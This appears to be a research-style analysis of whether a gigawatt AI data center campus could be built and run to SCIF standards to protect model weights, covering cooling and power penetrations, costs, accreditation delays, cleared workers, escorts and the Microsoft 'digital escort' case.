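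Nobody has publicly reported a theft of model weights from a classified system, but this is only weak evidence that the systems are secure. Agencies rarely announce such losses and may not notice a careful theft. If a theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, someone who initially put the chance that one had happened at 50 percent should still put it at 44 percent after hearing of none. The record is also short, since few models have been on these networks for more than two years. Spies may also have had easier places to steal the models.

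Other kinds of secrets have leaked from accredited buildings. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, downloaded large numbers of classified files before 2013, including some that officials said he should not have been able to access. Accreditation does not stop a person who is allowed inside. Nextgov reported that the CIA's cloud would log all activity so that staff could analyze it almost immediately. An AI company would want similar logs whether or not it had a SCIF.

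### Amazon's plan for 1.3 gigawatts

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction to start in 2026. The announcement is not evidence that the government will get a gigawatt-scale SCIF.

The 1.3 gigawatts are divided among Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified government work and needs no SCIF. Amazon has not said how much each group will receive, so the Top Secret share could be most of the total or a small part of it. As a hypothetical example, an equal split would give the Top Secret regions about 430 megawatts. If Amazon spread this evenly over two regions with three availability zones each, every zone would get about 72 megawatts, roughly the capacity of the Utah Data Center, which the NSA built more than a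 decade ago.

The cost figures work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. Nobody can tell how much of that pays for security without knowing how much of the capacity is classified.

There was little public sign of progress by late 2026. In June, Amazon mentioned the $50 billion expansion in a single sentence that named no site and reported no finished building. An undated AWS newsletter describes the plan in similarly general terms. Amazon may well have started work without announcing it, since it would have good reasons not to publicize the location of a Top Secret data center. But the 1.3 gigawatts should count as planned capacity, not evidence of what agencies have accredited.

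The most specific new commitment came in August 2026, when Amazon and NVIDIA said they planned to supply 100,000 GPUs for government work at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above". Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud systems that hold information up to Secret, so some or all of these GPUs might never process Top Secret data. At the power density of the hypothetical campus, they would need about 185 megawatts for computing. If they were all in one place, that site would use much more power than El Capitan, but the companies named no sites. They also did not say whether the GPUs were part of the $50 billion plan.

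Government work is still a small part of Amazon's business. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center*, puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion, more than four times the maximum for the government expansion. He also reports that American data centers with a combined 45 gigawatts of new capacity are in the pipeline. The government expansion's 1.3 gigawatts is about 3 percent of that. A supplier with so much commercial business has little reason to redesign its standard buildings around SCIF rules unless the government pays for it.

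In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and the defense contractor Leidos announced that they would offer AI computing to intelligence and defense agencies. CoreWeave plans to run its cloud platform inside data centers accredited as SCIFs, to both train and run models. This is closer to a SCIF for frontier AI than anything Amazon has described. But CoreWeave (2026) gives no location, size or opening date, and says deployment will depend on the government's needs and on federal funding. Separate proposals to build AI data centers on federal land have not yet produced a larger accredited site either.

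### Power inside one perimeter

The figures below compare the power of commercial AI campuses with that of classified sites and plans whose power is known or can be calculated. The commercial figures are Epoch AI's estimates and cover only computing equipment, while the Utah figure covers the whole facility, so the real gap is somewhat wider than it looks.

| Site or plan | Power | Classified? | In one place? |
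|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | About 30 MW | Yes | Yes, one machine |
| NSA Utah Data Center | About 65 MW | Yes, Top Secret | Yes, but the number of SCIFs is not public |
| Amazon and NVIDIA's 100,000 government GPUs (planned) | About 185 MW, calculated | Yes, Secret and above | Not stated |
| Colossus 2 | About 946 MW | No | Yes |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | About 1,037 MW | No | Yes |
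| Amazon's government expansion (planned) | Nearly 1,300 MW | Partly | No, several regions |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin (planned for 2028) | 2,263 MW | No | Yes |

New Carlisle is about 16 times as large as the Utah Data Center. The government could have larger classified sites that it has not disclosed, but a secret gigawatt campus is unlikely because satellite images would show its substations and rows of cooling equipment. A secret site of 100 or 200 megawatts would be much easier to miss, especially on a military base.

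The NSA's Utah data center is already comparable in floor area to a large commercial campus, at 1.5 million square feet. Most SCIF rules concern walls, doors and openings, whose number depends more on a building's size and shape than on its power use, so the perimeter around a gigawatt campus might need to be only a few times longer than Utah's. Cooling pipes, electrical lines and maintenance staff do increase with power. Utah's record is a poor guide to those, because its computers were far less dense than current AI racks.

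A company could stay close to precedent by dividing its campus into blocks of about 65 megawatts and having each accredited separately. A one-gigawatt campus would need about 15 blocks. There is no public precedent for accrediting a whole campus with anywhere near that much power as a single SCIF.

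## Engineering estimates for a gigawatt campus

No accredited site draws close to a gigawatt, so the best way to judge whether SCIF rules would work for a gigawatt campus is to work out what would have to pass through its walls. Most of the difficulty comes from cooling, power and network connections, and very little from the walls themselves.

### The example campus

The example campus draws 1,000 MW, of which 850 MW reaches the computers. It is about as large as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI puts at 824 MW of IT power. The campus's ratio of total power to IT power is about 1.18. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, so the example campus is fairly efficient.

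Each rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 132 kW, the figure that the manufacturer HPE gives for its version of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* gives 125 to 135 kW for the same design, and HPE gives 132 to 140 kW for the later GB300. Dividing 850 MW by 132 kW yields about 6,400 racks, which hold about 460,000 GPUs. Other reasonable assumptions change the totals only moderately:

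| Assumption | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Example campus | 6,400 | 460,000 |
| 125 kW per rack | 6,800 | 490,000 |
| 140 kW per rack | 6,100 | 437,000 |
| Less efficient site (ratio of 1.4) | 5,400 | 390,000 |
| 14 percent extra power for other IT equipment | 5,650 | 407,000 |
| NVIDIA's figure for its newer Rubin GPUs | 5,600 | 400,000 |

Epoch AI includes the 14 percent in its own estimates, so the example probably has somewhat too many GPUs. The Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA, which lists 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site and says the racks are in full production. NVIDIA planned racks of up to 600 kW for late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025), and 850 MW would supply only about 1,400 such racks. The total heat would be the same, so most of the estimates below would not change.

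The layout is more of a guess, since companies rarely publish floor plans. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene draws 147 MW, which suggests about seven buildings for a gigawatt. This estimate assumes that each building has one story, measures 200 meters on a side and contains eight data halls, each 50 meters on a side. The campus would then have 56 halls with about 114 racks each, and roughly 3 million square feet of floor space, twice the reported size of the NSA's Utah Data Center.

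### Carrying the heat through the wall

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, and water or air has to carry it away:

volume per second = heat ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

Removing one gigawatt of heat takes about 24 cubic meters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. At 2.5 meters per second, that flow needs pipes with a total cross-section of about 10 square meters going in and the same coming out. Each building would need roughly two supply pipes and two return pipes, each a meter across. The flow estimate is slightly high because some of the gigawatt runs cooling equipment outside the perimeter.

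A person could crawl through a drained pipe that wide. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rule on bars for large ducts doesn't mention water pipes, but an accrediting official might reasonably want bars in the pipes anyway. Keeping every pipe under the rule's 96-square-inch threshold would take about 155 supply pipes and 155 return pipes across the campus, which would be harder to inspect than a few large pipes with bars.

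Air cooling is much harder to accommodate than water cooling. In HPE's GB200 rack, water removes 115 kW of heat and air removes the other 17 kW. In the GB300, air still removes about a tenth of the heat because the optical network modules, storage drives and power boards are air-cooled, according to Lenovo. Across the campus, that is about 100 MW. If the air warms by 12°C and moves at 5 meters per second, it needs about 1,400 square meters of openings, more than 20,000 times the 96-square-inch threshold. This is equivalent to a slot 25 centimeters high around every building, plus a second slot to let fresh air in. One type of grille permitted by the Tech Spec can be as little as 80 percent open, which would raise the required area to about 1,750 square meters.

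To block radio signals at 10 GHz, the builder would have to fill the outgoing openings with about six million metal tubes, each 1.5 centimeters wide, which would be close to absurd.

The solution is to recirculate the air inside the building. Fans blow it through coils filled with cool water and return it to the racks, while the water carries the heat out through pipes. For 100 MW, the extra water needs pipes with a total cross-section of only about one square meter in each direction, instead of 1,400 square meters of duct. People still need fresh air, but an opening of 0.1 square meters could supply 50 people in a building at 10 liters a second each. The owner has to choose this design early, because not all cooling equipment works this way. Supermicro also sells units for sites without a water supply, which release the racks' heat into the air. If the whole campus used those units and blew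 the heated air outside, it would need about 12,000 square meters of openings.

A second set of heat exchangers can separate the liquid that runs through the racks from the water that leaves the building. Contractors who work on the cooling plant outside would never touch the liquid that reaches the chips. Supermicro's largest unit for this purpose, which stands in the row with the racks, handles 1.3 MW, so the campus would need about 600. The drawback is that the pumps are inside the secure area, where only cleared or escorted technicians can repair them.

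### One power entry or two

One large transmission line could in principle meet the Tech Spec's preference for a single electrical entry at the campus fence, since a gigawatt at 345 kilovolts is a current of about 1,700 amperes. But a fault on that line would stop the whole campus, so a sensible owner would bring in at least two lines by separate routes.

At the building wall, the voltage is lower and there are more cables. If the substation distributes power at 34.5 kilovolts, each building draws about 2,400 amperes. That takes four 600-ampere circuits, or eight with a full second supply. All four circuits in a set can share an opening, so two openings per building would be enough, or 14 for the campus. That seems a modest exception, given how many cooling pipes the accrediting official would have to approve anyway.

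Placing the transformers is a harder choice. DoD prefers to keep them outside the secure area, but then more current has to cross the wall, because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. NVIDIA and its partners are developing 800-volt direct-current equipment for gigawatt sites. If the transformers and converters were outside a data hall, very thick copper bars would have to carry about 19,000 amperes through its wall at that voltage. Bringing in the same power at 34.5 kilovolts takes only about 250 amperes, but it puts the transformers inside the perimeter, where electricians have to work on them.

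Backup generation is less of a problem because it doesn't have to cover the campus's full load, which would take more than 330 diesel generators of 3 MW each. DoD asks only for enough to run essential equipment, along with batteries to bridge the gap until the generators start and, for some critical operations, at least one spare. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup capacity than their peak load. A training run can restart from its last checkpoint after a power cut, but the alarms, key servers, storage and some of the pumps should keep running. If these drew 50 MW, 17 generators and a spare would be enough, and all 18 could stand outside the secure buildings.

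### Systems that control the cooling and power

An attack on the cooling controls could force the chips to slow down or switch off within seconds. If each GB200 rack held 50 liters of coolant and the pumps stopped, the rack's 115 kW of liquid-cooled heat would warm that coolant by 10°C in about 18 seconds. The campus would need about 14,000 cubic meters of stored cold water, nearly six Olympic swimming pools, to keep running through a ten-minute cooling failure.

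The owner must list the outside connections of building-control systems, but the Tech Spec doesn't ban them or limit what a contractor may do through them. It is stricter about telecommunications equipment, for which it allows remote maintenance from a SCIF or an adjacent controlled area over an encrypted link. An AI company would do well to apply that rule to pumps and chillers too, although it would lose the remote support that manufacturers often provide.

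DoD is stricter, requiring control systems in mission-critical facilities to meet at least the "moderate" level for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Moderate confidentiality is probably enough for pump settings. But false readings could damage a building with more than $3 billion of computing hardware, so there is a strong case for requiring a higher level of integrity.

AI-run cooling would make it harder to isolate the secure machines from the cooling plant outside. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk for its July workshop about AI systems that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy use together. Such a system works best with a forecast of the computing load, so data has to pass from the secure machines to the plant.

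The owner could limit the heat data leaving the halls to one 16-bit reading per hall each minute, sent through a one-way link. With 56 halls, that is about 15 bits per second. Even if malicious software controlled every bit, a terabyte of weights would take about 17,000 years to leak. A 256-bit key would take about 17 seconds, so machines that handle keys should not be able to influence the readings.

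### Campus, building, hall or rack

Wall length grows more slowly than floor area. Merging all seven buildings into one square building with the same total floor area would give it seven times the floor area of each original but only about 2.6 times the wall length. Splitting the space into smaller SCIFs increases the total wall length. The table assumes that walls are 8 meters high and that every perimeter except a rack has one main door, one loading door and, for every 50 meters of wall, one emergency exit. Each rack has a front and a back door.

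| Boundary | Separate perimeters | Total wall length | Walls, floors and ceilings | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus under one roof | 1 | 2.1 km | 577,000 m² | 44 |
| Each building | 7 | 5.6 km | 605,000 m² | 126 |
| Each data hall | 56 | 11.2 km | 370,000 m² | 336 |
| Each rack | 6,400 | 21 km | 56,000 m² | 12,800 |

Making the whole campus one SCIF would require merging its buildings under a single roof, because a fence cannot provide the floor and ceiling a SCIF needs. The building would have very little wall for its size, but people at the center would be 265 meters from the nearest outside door. Fire officials would probably require protected exit routes through the middle. Everyone on site would also be inside the secure area, including technicians who came only to fix a chiller, unless the owner put the chillers and other plant equipment in separate buildings.

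Separate halls keep more of these people out and let an owner close one hall without stopping the rest. But they also require more inspections and produce more alarms. If each hall were one alarm partition and had the one false alarm a month that the Tech Spec allows, guards would answer nearly two a day across the campus. With one partition per building, they would answer about one every four days. Testing the sensors is manageable. If one motion sensor covers 100 square meters and takes ten minutes to test, testing the 1,400 sensors in the halls takes about 230 hours every six months.

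DoD also tells designers to keep both sides of the perimeter walls clear of obstructions above the ceiling, so that inspectors can look for signs of secret entry. A clear strip one meter wide inside the walls would take up 2 percent of the floor if the perimeter is the building, and 8 percent if it is the hall. The roof is a bigger inspection job, because it covers 28 hectares across the seven buildings.

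A shield has to cover the floor and ceiling, which make up most of a building's surface, so enclosing every rack would take less than a tenth as much metal as enclosing every building. But each rack would need openings for two coolant pipes, two power feeds and a bundle of fibers. Installers would have to treat about 32,000 of these openings in total, and any of them could weaken the shield. Each enclosure would also need its own coil to cool the air inside.

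A shielded rack could not replace the SCIF, because technicians have to open it and the surrounding hall must be secure when they do. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore calls for shielded racks inside secure rooms, and only for machines that handle the most sensitive models.

The network is the best reason to draw a large boundary. By NVIDIA's figures, a Vera Rubin rack can send about 16 terabytes a second to other racks, enough to move a terabyte of weights in 0.06 seconds. Wherever the perimeter cuts through that network, the owner has to protect very fast links that could carry data out. The Tech Spec requires unencrypted cables that carry SCI between accredited SCIFs to run in a protected distribution system, typically a hardened or alarmed conduit.

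Thiergart and colleagues go further, requiring each group of machines with direct access to the weights to sit in a single facility, with a cap on how much data can leave. Anything above the cap must travel on encrypted drives. If "facility" means one building, the largest ordinary training run on the example campus could use only about 66,000 of its 460,000 GPUs. They acknowledge in the draft that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

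The best compromise for most owners would probably be one perimeter in each building, around all eight halls. The walls would total about 4 kilometers, a little over a third of the length needed to enclose each hall separately. Transformers and large pumps could stand in the outer part of the building, where contractors could work on them without entering the SCIF. This layout also follows DoD's advice to merge neighboring secure spaces and, in large facilities, to put the most secure area in the center, on an upper floor or in the basement. A company training one model across the whole campus would still need protected, high-capacity links between the buildings, and could not meet the SL5 draft's cap if "facility" means one building.

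### What the secure buildings would cost

Area Development puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At that rate, building all 3 million square feet of the campus as a SCIF would cost $1.05 billion to $3 billion. Securing only the data halls, which take up half the floor area, would cost half as much.

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, 850 MW would cost about $22 billion for computing hardware and $10 billion for everything else. SCIF construction at the published rates would therefore equal 5 to 14 percent of the cost of the hardware, or 3 to 9 percent of the cost of the whole project.

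These percentages could be too high or too low. The published rate presumably covers the entire cost of a secure room, including ordinary work that a data center needs anyway, and it reflects small spaces with a lot of wall. A square SCIF of 1,000 square feet has about 20 times as much wall per square foot of floor as one of the example buildings. But the rate probably doesn't allow for meter-wide pipes or full radio shielding around a hall that draws 15 MW. An ordinary AI data center already costs about $3,400 per square foot, excluding computers, so the top SCIF rate is not especially high by the industry's standards. Even if the true cost were twice the upper figure, a company that could afford the chips for such a campus could probably afford the secure construction.

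### Why time is a tighter limit than walls

Hardware loses value while it sits idle awaiting accreditation. If $22 billion of computing equipment has a useful life of five years, each idle month wastes about $370 million. A 12-month wait would cost $4.4 billion, more than the highest estimate for the secure construction. In early 2025 Area Development warned that accreditation could take 24 to 36 months instead of the usual 12 to 18. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so accreditation could take longer than construction if it slows that much.

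An owner can avoid much of this loss by ordering the chips later or by getting approvals during construction. If accreditation added only three months after the racks were ready, the loss would fall to about $1.1 billion. Accreditation that fast depends on the accrediting official having enough staff to keep up with the project, and the owner cannot pay for more.

Construction labor is probably a smaller obstacle. The Tech Spec says that SCIFs inside the United States should be built by American companies using US citizens or, failing that, permanent residents and other protected groups such as refugees. It does not generally require builders to have clearances, and the accrediting official can accept other workers with precautions. Labor could become the biggest constraint once the campus opens, because everyone who enters to repair a rack will need SCI access or an escort.

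### Converting a campus that already exists

Some SCIF features are fairly easy to add to a working data center. An owner can replace locks, install alarms and cameras, and close off unused cables without moving many racks. Many data centers probably also have masonry or concrete walls strong enough to serve in place of the walls that SCIF standards specify.

Shielding is much harder to add, because a full enclosure needs metal under the racks as well as above them. Area Development says some existing SCIFs will have to be stripped to the bare shell for radio shielding. On the example campus, emptying one building would idle about $3.2 billion of computing hardware, costing roughly $53 million a month. An air-cooled building would be worse, because the owner would have to replace the cooling system before closing the large openings.

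An owner also cannot easily check what is already inside the walls. A construction security plan helps to stop anyone from hiding a device in a new SCIF, but it comes too late for a finished building. Outside the United States, the Tech Spec requires "maximum demolition" when an owner extends a SCIF into space that was not controlled at the Secret level. Domestic projects face no such blanket rule, but the same concern applies to a data center that hundreds of unvetted contractors built in a hurry.

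Cost has already made owners of much smaller secure rooms selective about which ones they convert. The Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 30* (2026) says most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which of their secure areas were critical. An AI company could likewise convert only one building, for its most sensitive models, ideally when the racks are due for replacement.

New buildings offer a much better opportunity to apply SCIF standards. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to its highest level of security within six months of deciding to, which is far too little time to put up a building. Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrate on measures that take years to prepare. For a campus now being designed, the most useful preparations would be to keep hot air inside the halls, leave the walls accessible to inspectors, and, before the racks arrive, lay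 any shielding that must go under the floor. The builder can also install spare conduits for future cables, since the Tech Spec allows spare conduits that are filled with soundproofing and capped.

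## Cleared workers, escorts and maintenance contractors

Everyone who enters a working SCIF, including maintenance contractors, needs either SCI access or an escort. This is a minor nuisance in a small office, where few things break and staff can lock their papers away before a contractor arrives. At an AI campus, contractors would probably come every day, often to work on or near the machines that hold the protected information.

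### Who may build, repair and visit

The rules are loosest during construction, when the building holds nothing secret. Inside the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center prefers US citizens for this work but does not require them. If a builder uses non-citizens, including permanent residents and refugees, the accrediting official must ensure that precautions are taken and documented in the construction security plan. However, only US citizens may install and test alarm systems.

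Once the SCIF is operating, the owner should use maintenance staff with SCI access "to the extent possible". A cleared escort must accompany uncleared visitors and keep them in sight the whole time. The site's security officer briefs the escorts and decides, case by case, how many visitors each may watch. The visitor log records each visitor's name, employer, citizenship and reason for visiting. Lights or signs warn people inside that an uncleared visitor is present. Emergency crews can enter without waiting for these steps and are escorted as far as practical.

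For telecommunications equipment, the escort must also be "technically knowledgeable". The Tech Spec doesn't require this of escorts for people who service cooling controllers, although a bad software update to a controller could be just as harmful. Contractors' diagnostic computers must stay under control within the SCIF, and staff must prevent classified data from moving onto them.

Some of these rules are easy to follow at scale. For example, someone with SCI access must watch any open perimeter door. If a loading door were open for 15 minutes for each new rack, replacing all 6,400 racks on the example campus would take 1,600 hours of watching, or roughly one person's working year.

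The rule for Type III compartmented areas, where people may store compartmented information, is much harder to meet. Visitors may enter only when all the information they are not admitted to is in containers and out of sight. A running server cannot go in a safe, so the rule, read literally, would keep an uncleared technician out of a live data hall in such an area, even with an escort. The owner would have to persuade the accrediting official to treat locked racks as containers, or shut down and clear the machines before each visit.

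### Clearance times and the supply of cleared workers

A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes about eight months. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025) the figure was 227 days, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site for people with clearances. That number covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the government's background investigations, has since begun to report the average for all cases. By that measure, ClearanceJobs reports these times for industry in mid-2026:

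| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision on the results | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

The rise from 227 to 243 days may reflect the change in method rather than slower work. Government-wide figures are lower, at around 150 days for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases, but they include a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, 2026). The industry figure is therefore a better basis for a data center operator's planning.

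DCSA had about 117,000 pending investigations at the end of 2025, 56 percent fewer than in January of that year, according to the *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the backlog fell to a low of 98,000 in January 2026, then rose to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Investigations still became faster over this period, though a larger backlog usually lengthens waits later.

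Part of the increase came from continuous vetting, in which the government checks records on cleared people automatically instead of reinvestigating them every few years. Each alert that needs a follow-up becomes a new case, and these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Contractors complain that an unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new program, and that DCSA gives no deadline for resolving it. A campus could therefore lose a cleared technician for an unknown period.

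None of these figures measures how long it takes to get access to an SCI compartment. Some intelligence agencies add their own steps, such as a polygraph test. According to GAO, the intelligence community's inspector general looked at seven organizations in 2023 and found that several did not accurately record how long clearances took. Eight months is probably best treated as a minimum for someone who starts without a clearance.

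Hiring people who already have a clearance is much faster. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to two days to approve a vetted worker's move within the Defense Department. About 80 percent of people in vetting can also start work on a preliminary decision, before the full investigation ends, but that decision doesn't by itself give them access to SCI.

About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of DCSA's total. If a gigawatt campus needed 500 cleared workers, 20 such campuses would need 10,000, or about 1 percent of that pool. The country therefore has enough cleared people in total, but the figure combines all clearance levels and occupations. It does not show how many are electricians, pipefitters or server technicians, or how many would move to a site such as Abilene.

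Skilled tradespeople are scarce even for jobs that don't require a clearance. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) gives an industry estimate that American construction needed 349,000 more workers in 2026, though this covers every kind of building. It also cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene were leaving for sites that paid at least three times as much. Electricians with offers like that have little reason to wait eight months for permission to start a job.

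### How many people work at an AI campus

Thousands of people build a large data center and a few hundred run it. Construction Owners reports about 6,000 construction workers and an expected 300 permanent jobs at OpenAI's Abilene site. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) describes the same general pattern, with some facilities keeping fewer than 10 percent as many workers as it took to build them.

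Companies' job estimates vary. In January 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the Abilene developers had guaranteed only 57 jobs, although one of them expected more than 100. Microsoft expected to have 791 employees and contractors across all its operating Texas data centers by the end of 2026. Oracle (2026) expects about 1,500 long-term jobs at its New Mexico campus, where permanent hiring is due to begin in 2027. The companies may be counting different kinds of jobs, since some of the Abilene jobs involve running gas turbines and would never require entering a data hall.

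The 850 MW example campus would have about 310 permanent staff, based on scaling up Abilene's staffing in proportion to power, with Epoch AI's figure of 824 MW for Abilene. An owner could apply for their clearances during construction if it already had a classified contract and a government sponsor.

If the campus opens in stages, construction workers may need escorts inside buildings that are already accredited. Suppose 5 percent of 6,000 workers spent full eight-hour shifts in one of these buildings. If breaks, briefings and paperwork left each escort six hours per shift to watch them, those 300 workers would need 400 escorts a day at one escort per worker, or 80 at one per five workers. Finishing each building before its accreditation is a much better plan.

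### Escorts for the example campus

Operators do not usually publish how many contractors visit each day, so the starting point has to be an assumption. Suppose 120 contractors enter the secure area of the example campus daily and stay for four hours each. That is one visitor for every 53 racks. An escort works 225 shifts a year, so covering every day of the year takes 365 ÷ 225, or about 1.62, employees for each escort on duty:

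escorts employed = (visitors per day × hours per visit) ÷ (visitors per escort × useful hours per shift) × 1.62

The visitors spend 480 hours a day on site. At a ratio of 1:1 and six useful hours per shift, the campus needs 80 escorts on duty and 130 on the payroll. At 1:5 it needs 16 on duty and 26 on the payroll. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Escorts employed at 1:1 | Escorts employed at 1:5 |
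|---|---|---|
| Base case | 130 | 26 |
| 30 visitors a day | 32 | 6 |
| 480 visitors a day | 519 | 104 |
| 2 hours per visit | 65 | 13 |
| 8 hours per visit | 260 | 52 |
| 5 useful hours per shift | 156 | 31 |
| 7 useful hours per shift | 111 | 22 |

The number of visitors matters most because it is the least certain. It depends heavily on how often parts fail and how much of the repair work the permanent staff can do. An operator with an existing campus could replace the guess with a count from a month of its own visitor logs.

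The escort ratio may be less flexible than it looks, because one escort can watch five people only if they work in the same place. If contractors usually arrive in pairs to do separate jobs, the ratio is at best 1:2, and the campus needs 65 escorts whatever its procedures allow. Tall racks also block the view, so one escort may not be able to watch five technicians spread along an aisle.

Finding 130 escorts would be harder than paying them. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $20 million a year, less than the computing hardware loses in value in two days. But they would add more than 40 percent to the permanent workforce, and all of them would need clearances. Under the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, only people in the highest of its five personnel tiers may escort anyone, so each visit would tie up one of the company's most trusted employees.

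### Microsoft's digital escorts

Having enough escorts does not help if they cannot understand the work they are watching. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held sensitive data just below the classified level, and the department required people who handled such data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft's workforce was global, and a former manager there said hiring Americans to do all the work would have made the cloud too expensive.

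Microsoft's solution was to put an American between the engineer and the system. It worked like this:

1. An engineer in China took on a support request.
2. A "digital escort" in the United States, who had a security clearance, met the engineer in a video call.
3. The engineer described the job briefly and sent the commands.
4. The escort copied the commands into the government's system.

The engineer never had direct access, but the escort often could not tell what the commands did. One contractor, Insight Global, employed about 50 escorts and advertised the job at $18 an hour and up. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only listed as desirable. A current escort told ProPublica that people got the jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would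 have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something malicious.

Microsoft had other safeguards, including activity logs and an internal review of requests, and Erickson argued that the engineers could disrupt only a limited set of systems. ProPublica did not find that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack. But logs are most useful after an attack, and the escort who spoke anonymously expected that someone would catch a malicious update, though perhaps not before it did damage.

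The government also seems to have known little about the practice. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts, but a security plan it gave the Defense Department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its cloud for other government agencies. An accrediting official who reads that "cleared personnel escort all maintenance staff" would do well to ask who the staff are and what the escorts know.

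Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud in July 2025. ProPublica reported that the department changed its rules in September. Staff from adversarial countries may no longer work on the systems, escorts must be qualified in the relevant technology, and logs must identify both the escort and the worker being escorted and record each command. In December, President Trump signed a law that bars anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that no foreign engineers should have access, but the September rules still allow engineers from countries that are not adversaries.

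The case involved remote work on unclassified systems, so it isn't direct evidence about escorts in a SCIF. An escort in a data hall can notice a technician pocketing a drive or opening the wrong rack, which a digital escort could not. But the escort has the same weakness as a digital escort when the technician plugs in a laptop to update a switch or a pump controller, because the escort sees only a progress bar. The owner could supply the laptop and the update after its own engineers had checked both. For work that needs judgment, the escort has to be about as skilled as the visitor, and an owner who has such a person might as well have that person do the repair.

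### Ways to need fewer escorts

Moving equipment out of the secure area is the simplest way to reduce visits. If half the 120 daily visitors came only to service transformers, large pumps and similar equipment, putting that equipment outside the perimeter would halve the number of escorts. However, uncleared people would then work on machines whose failure could shut down the campus. A company that worries mainly about stolen weights should find this acceptable, but a company that fears sabotage would still want to vet and watch those contractors.

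Another option is to clear the contractors. The 480 hours of work in the base case would take about 130 full-time technicians, the same as the number of escorts needed at a 1:1 ratio. At that ratio, clearing the technicians requires no more cleared people than escorting them, and it saves the escorts' wages. Clearing contractors is less attractive if the work is split among many specialists who each come a few times a year, because each would need a clearance. The US government also will not normally clear foreign engineers from an equipment maker. The best candidates for clearance are probably the server and cooling technicians who are on site most days, with escorts for everyone else.

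Cleared technicians can still be disloyal, and they work without anyone watching. RAND's experts considered bribery a promising method for a state's top-priority operation, and a cleared technician with free access to the racks is an obvious target. The SL5 Task Force's draft therefore requires two authorized people in secure areas at all times. If every repair needed two people, much of the labor saving would disappear.

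Robots could do some of the repetitive work, such as replacing drives or network modules, without a visitor entering the hall. But robots have cameras, storage and software from outside suppliers, and many use wireless links. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center classes wireless technology as high risk, so the accrediting official, the TEMPEST specialist and the computer security authority would all have to approve the links. Robots also need maintenance. Unless they are reliable and the owner's staff can repair them, robot technicians may have to visit in place of the other technicians.

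Swapping whole racks is more practical for some faults. Cleared staff would disconnect the faulty rack, remove its storage drives and wheel it to a repair room away from the live machines. Several contractors could work there under one escort, which makes the 1:5 ratio realistic. An idle rack is not very expensive. At $22 billion for 6,400 racks and a five-year life, each loses about $1,900 of its value a day. But a rack weighs well over a tonne and has coolant connections that can leak, so moving one for a single bad cable makes little sense. Where the design allows, staff could swap just the faulty tray, which holds a few of the rack's 72 GPUs.

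Together these measures could greatly reduce the number of escorts. Suppose that of the 120 visitors, 60 work only on plant outside the perimeter, 40 go to the repair room with one escort for every five visitors, and 20 need their own escort in the halls. The campus would then need about 30 escorts on its payroll instead of 130. It would also need more cleared staff to swap the equipment, so the total saving would be somewhat smaller.

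### Vetting without government records

A company that builds to the SCIF specification without accreditation cannot use government clearances, so it has to vet people itself. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long form for federal clearance applicants. For the most sensitive jobs, the company would also interview applicants and their references. They say that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need the government's help to protect against the most capable states.

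Private employers can still check identity, education, past jobs, court records and, with the applicant's permission, credit reports. ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Mitigate Insider Threats* explains that American employers may lawfully obtain and use arrest and conviction records, as long as the use is not discriminatory. These checks should catch many people with false credentials, serious debts or a history of theft. They would be less likely to catch someone whom a foreign intelligence service had chosen for a clean record.

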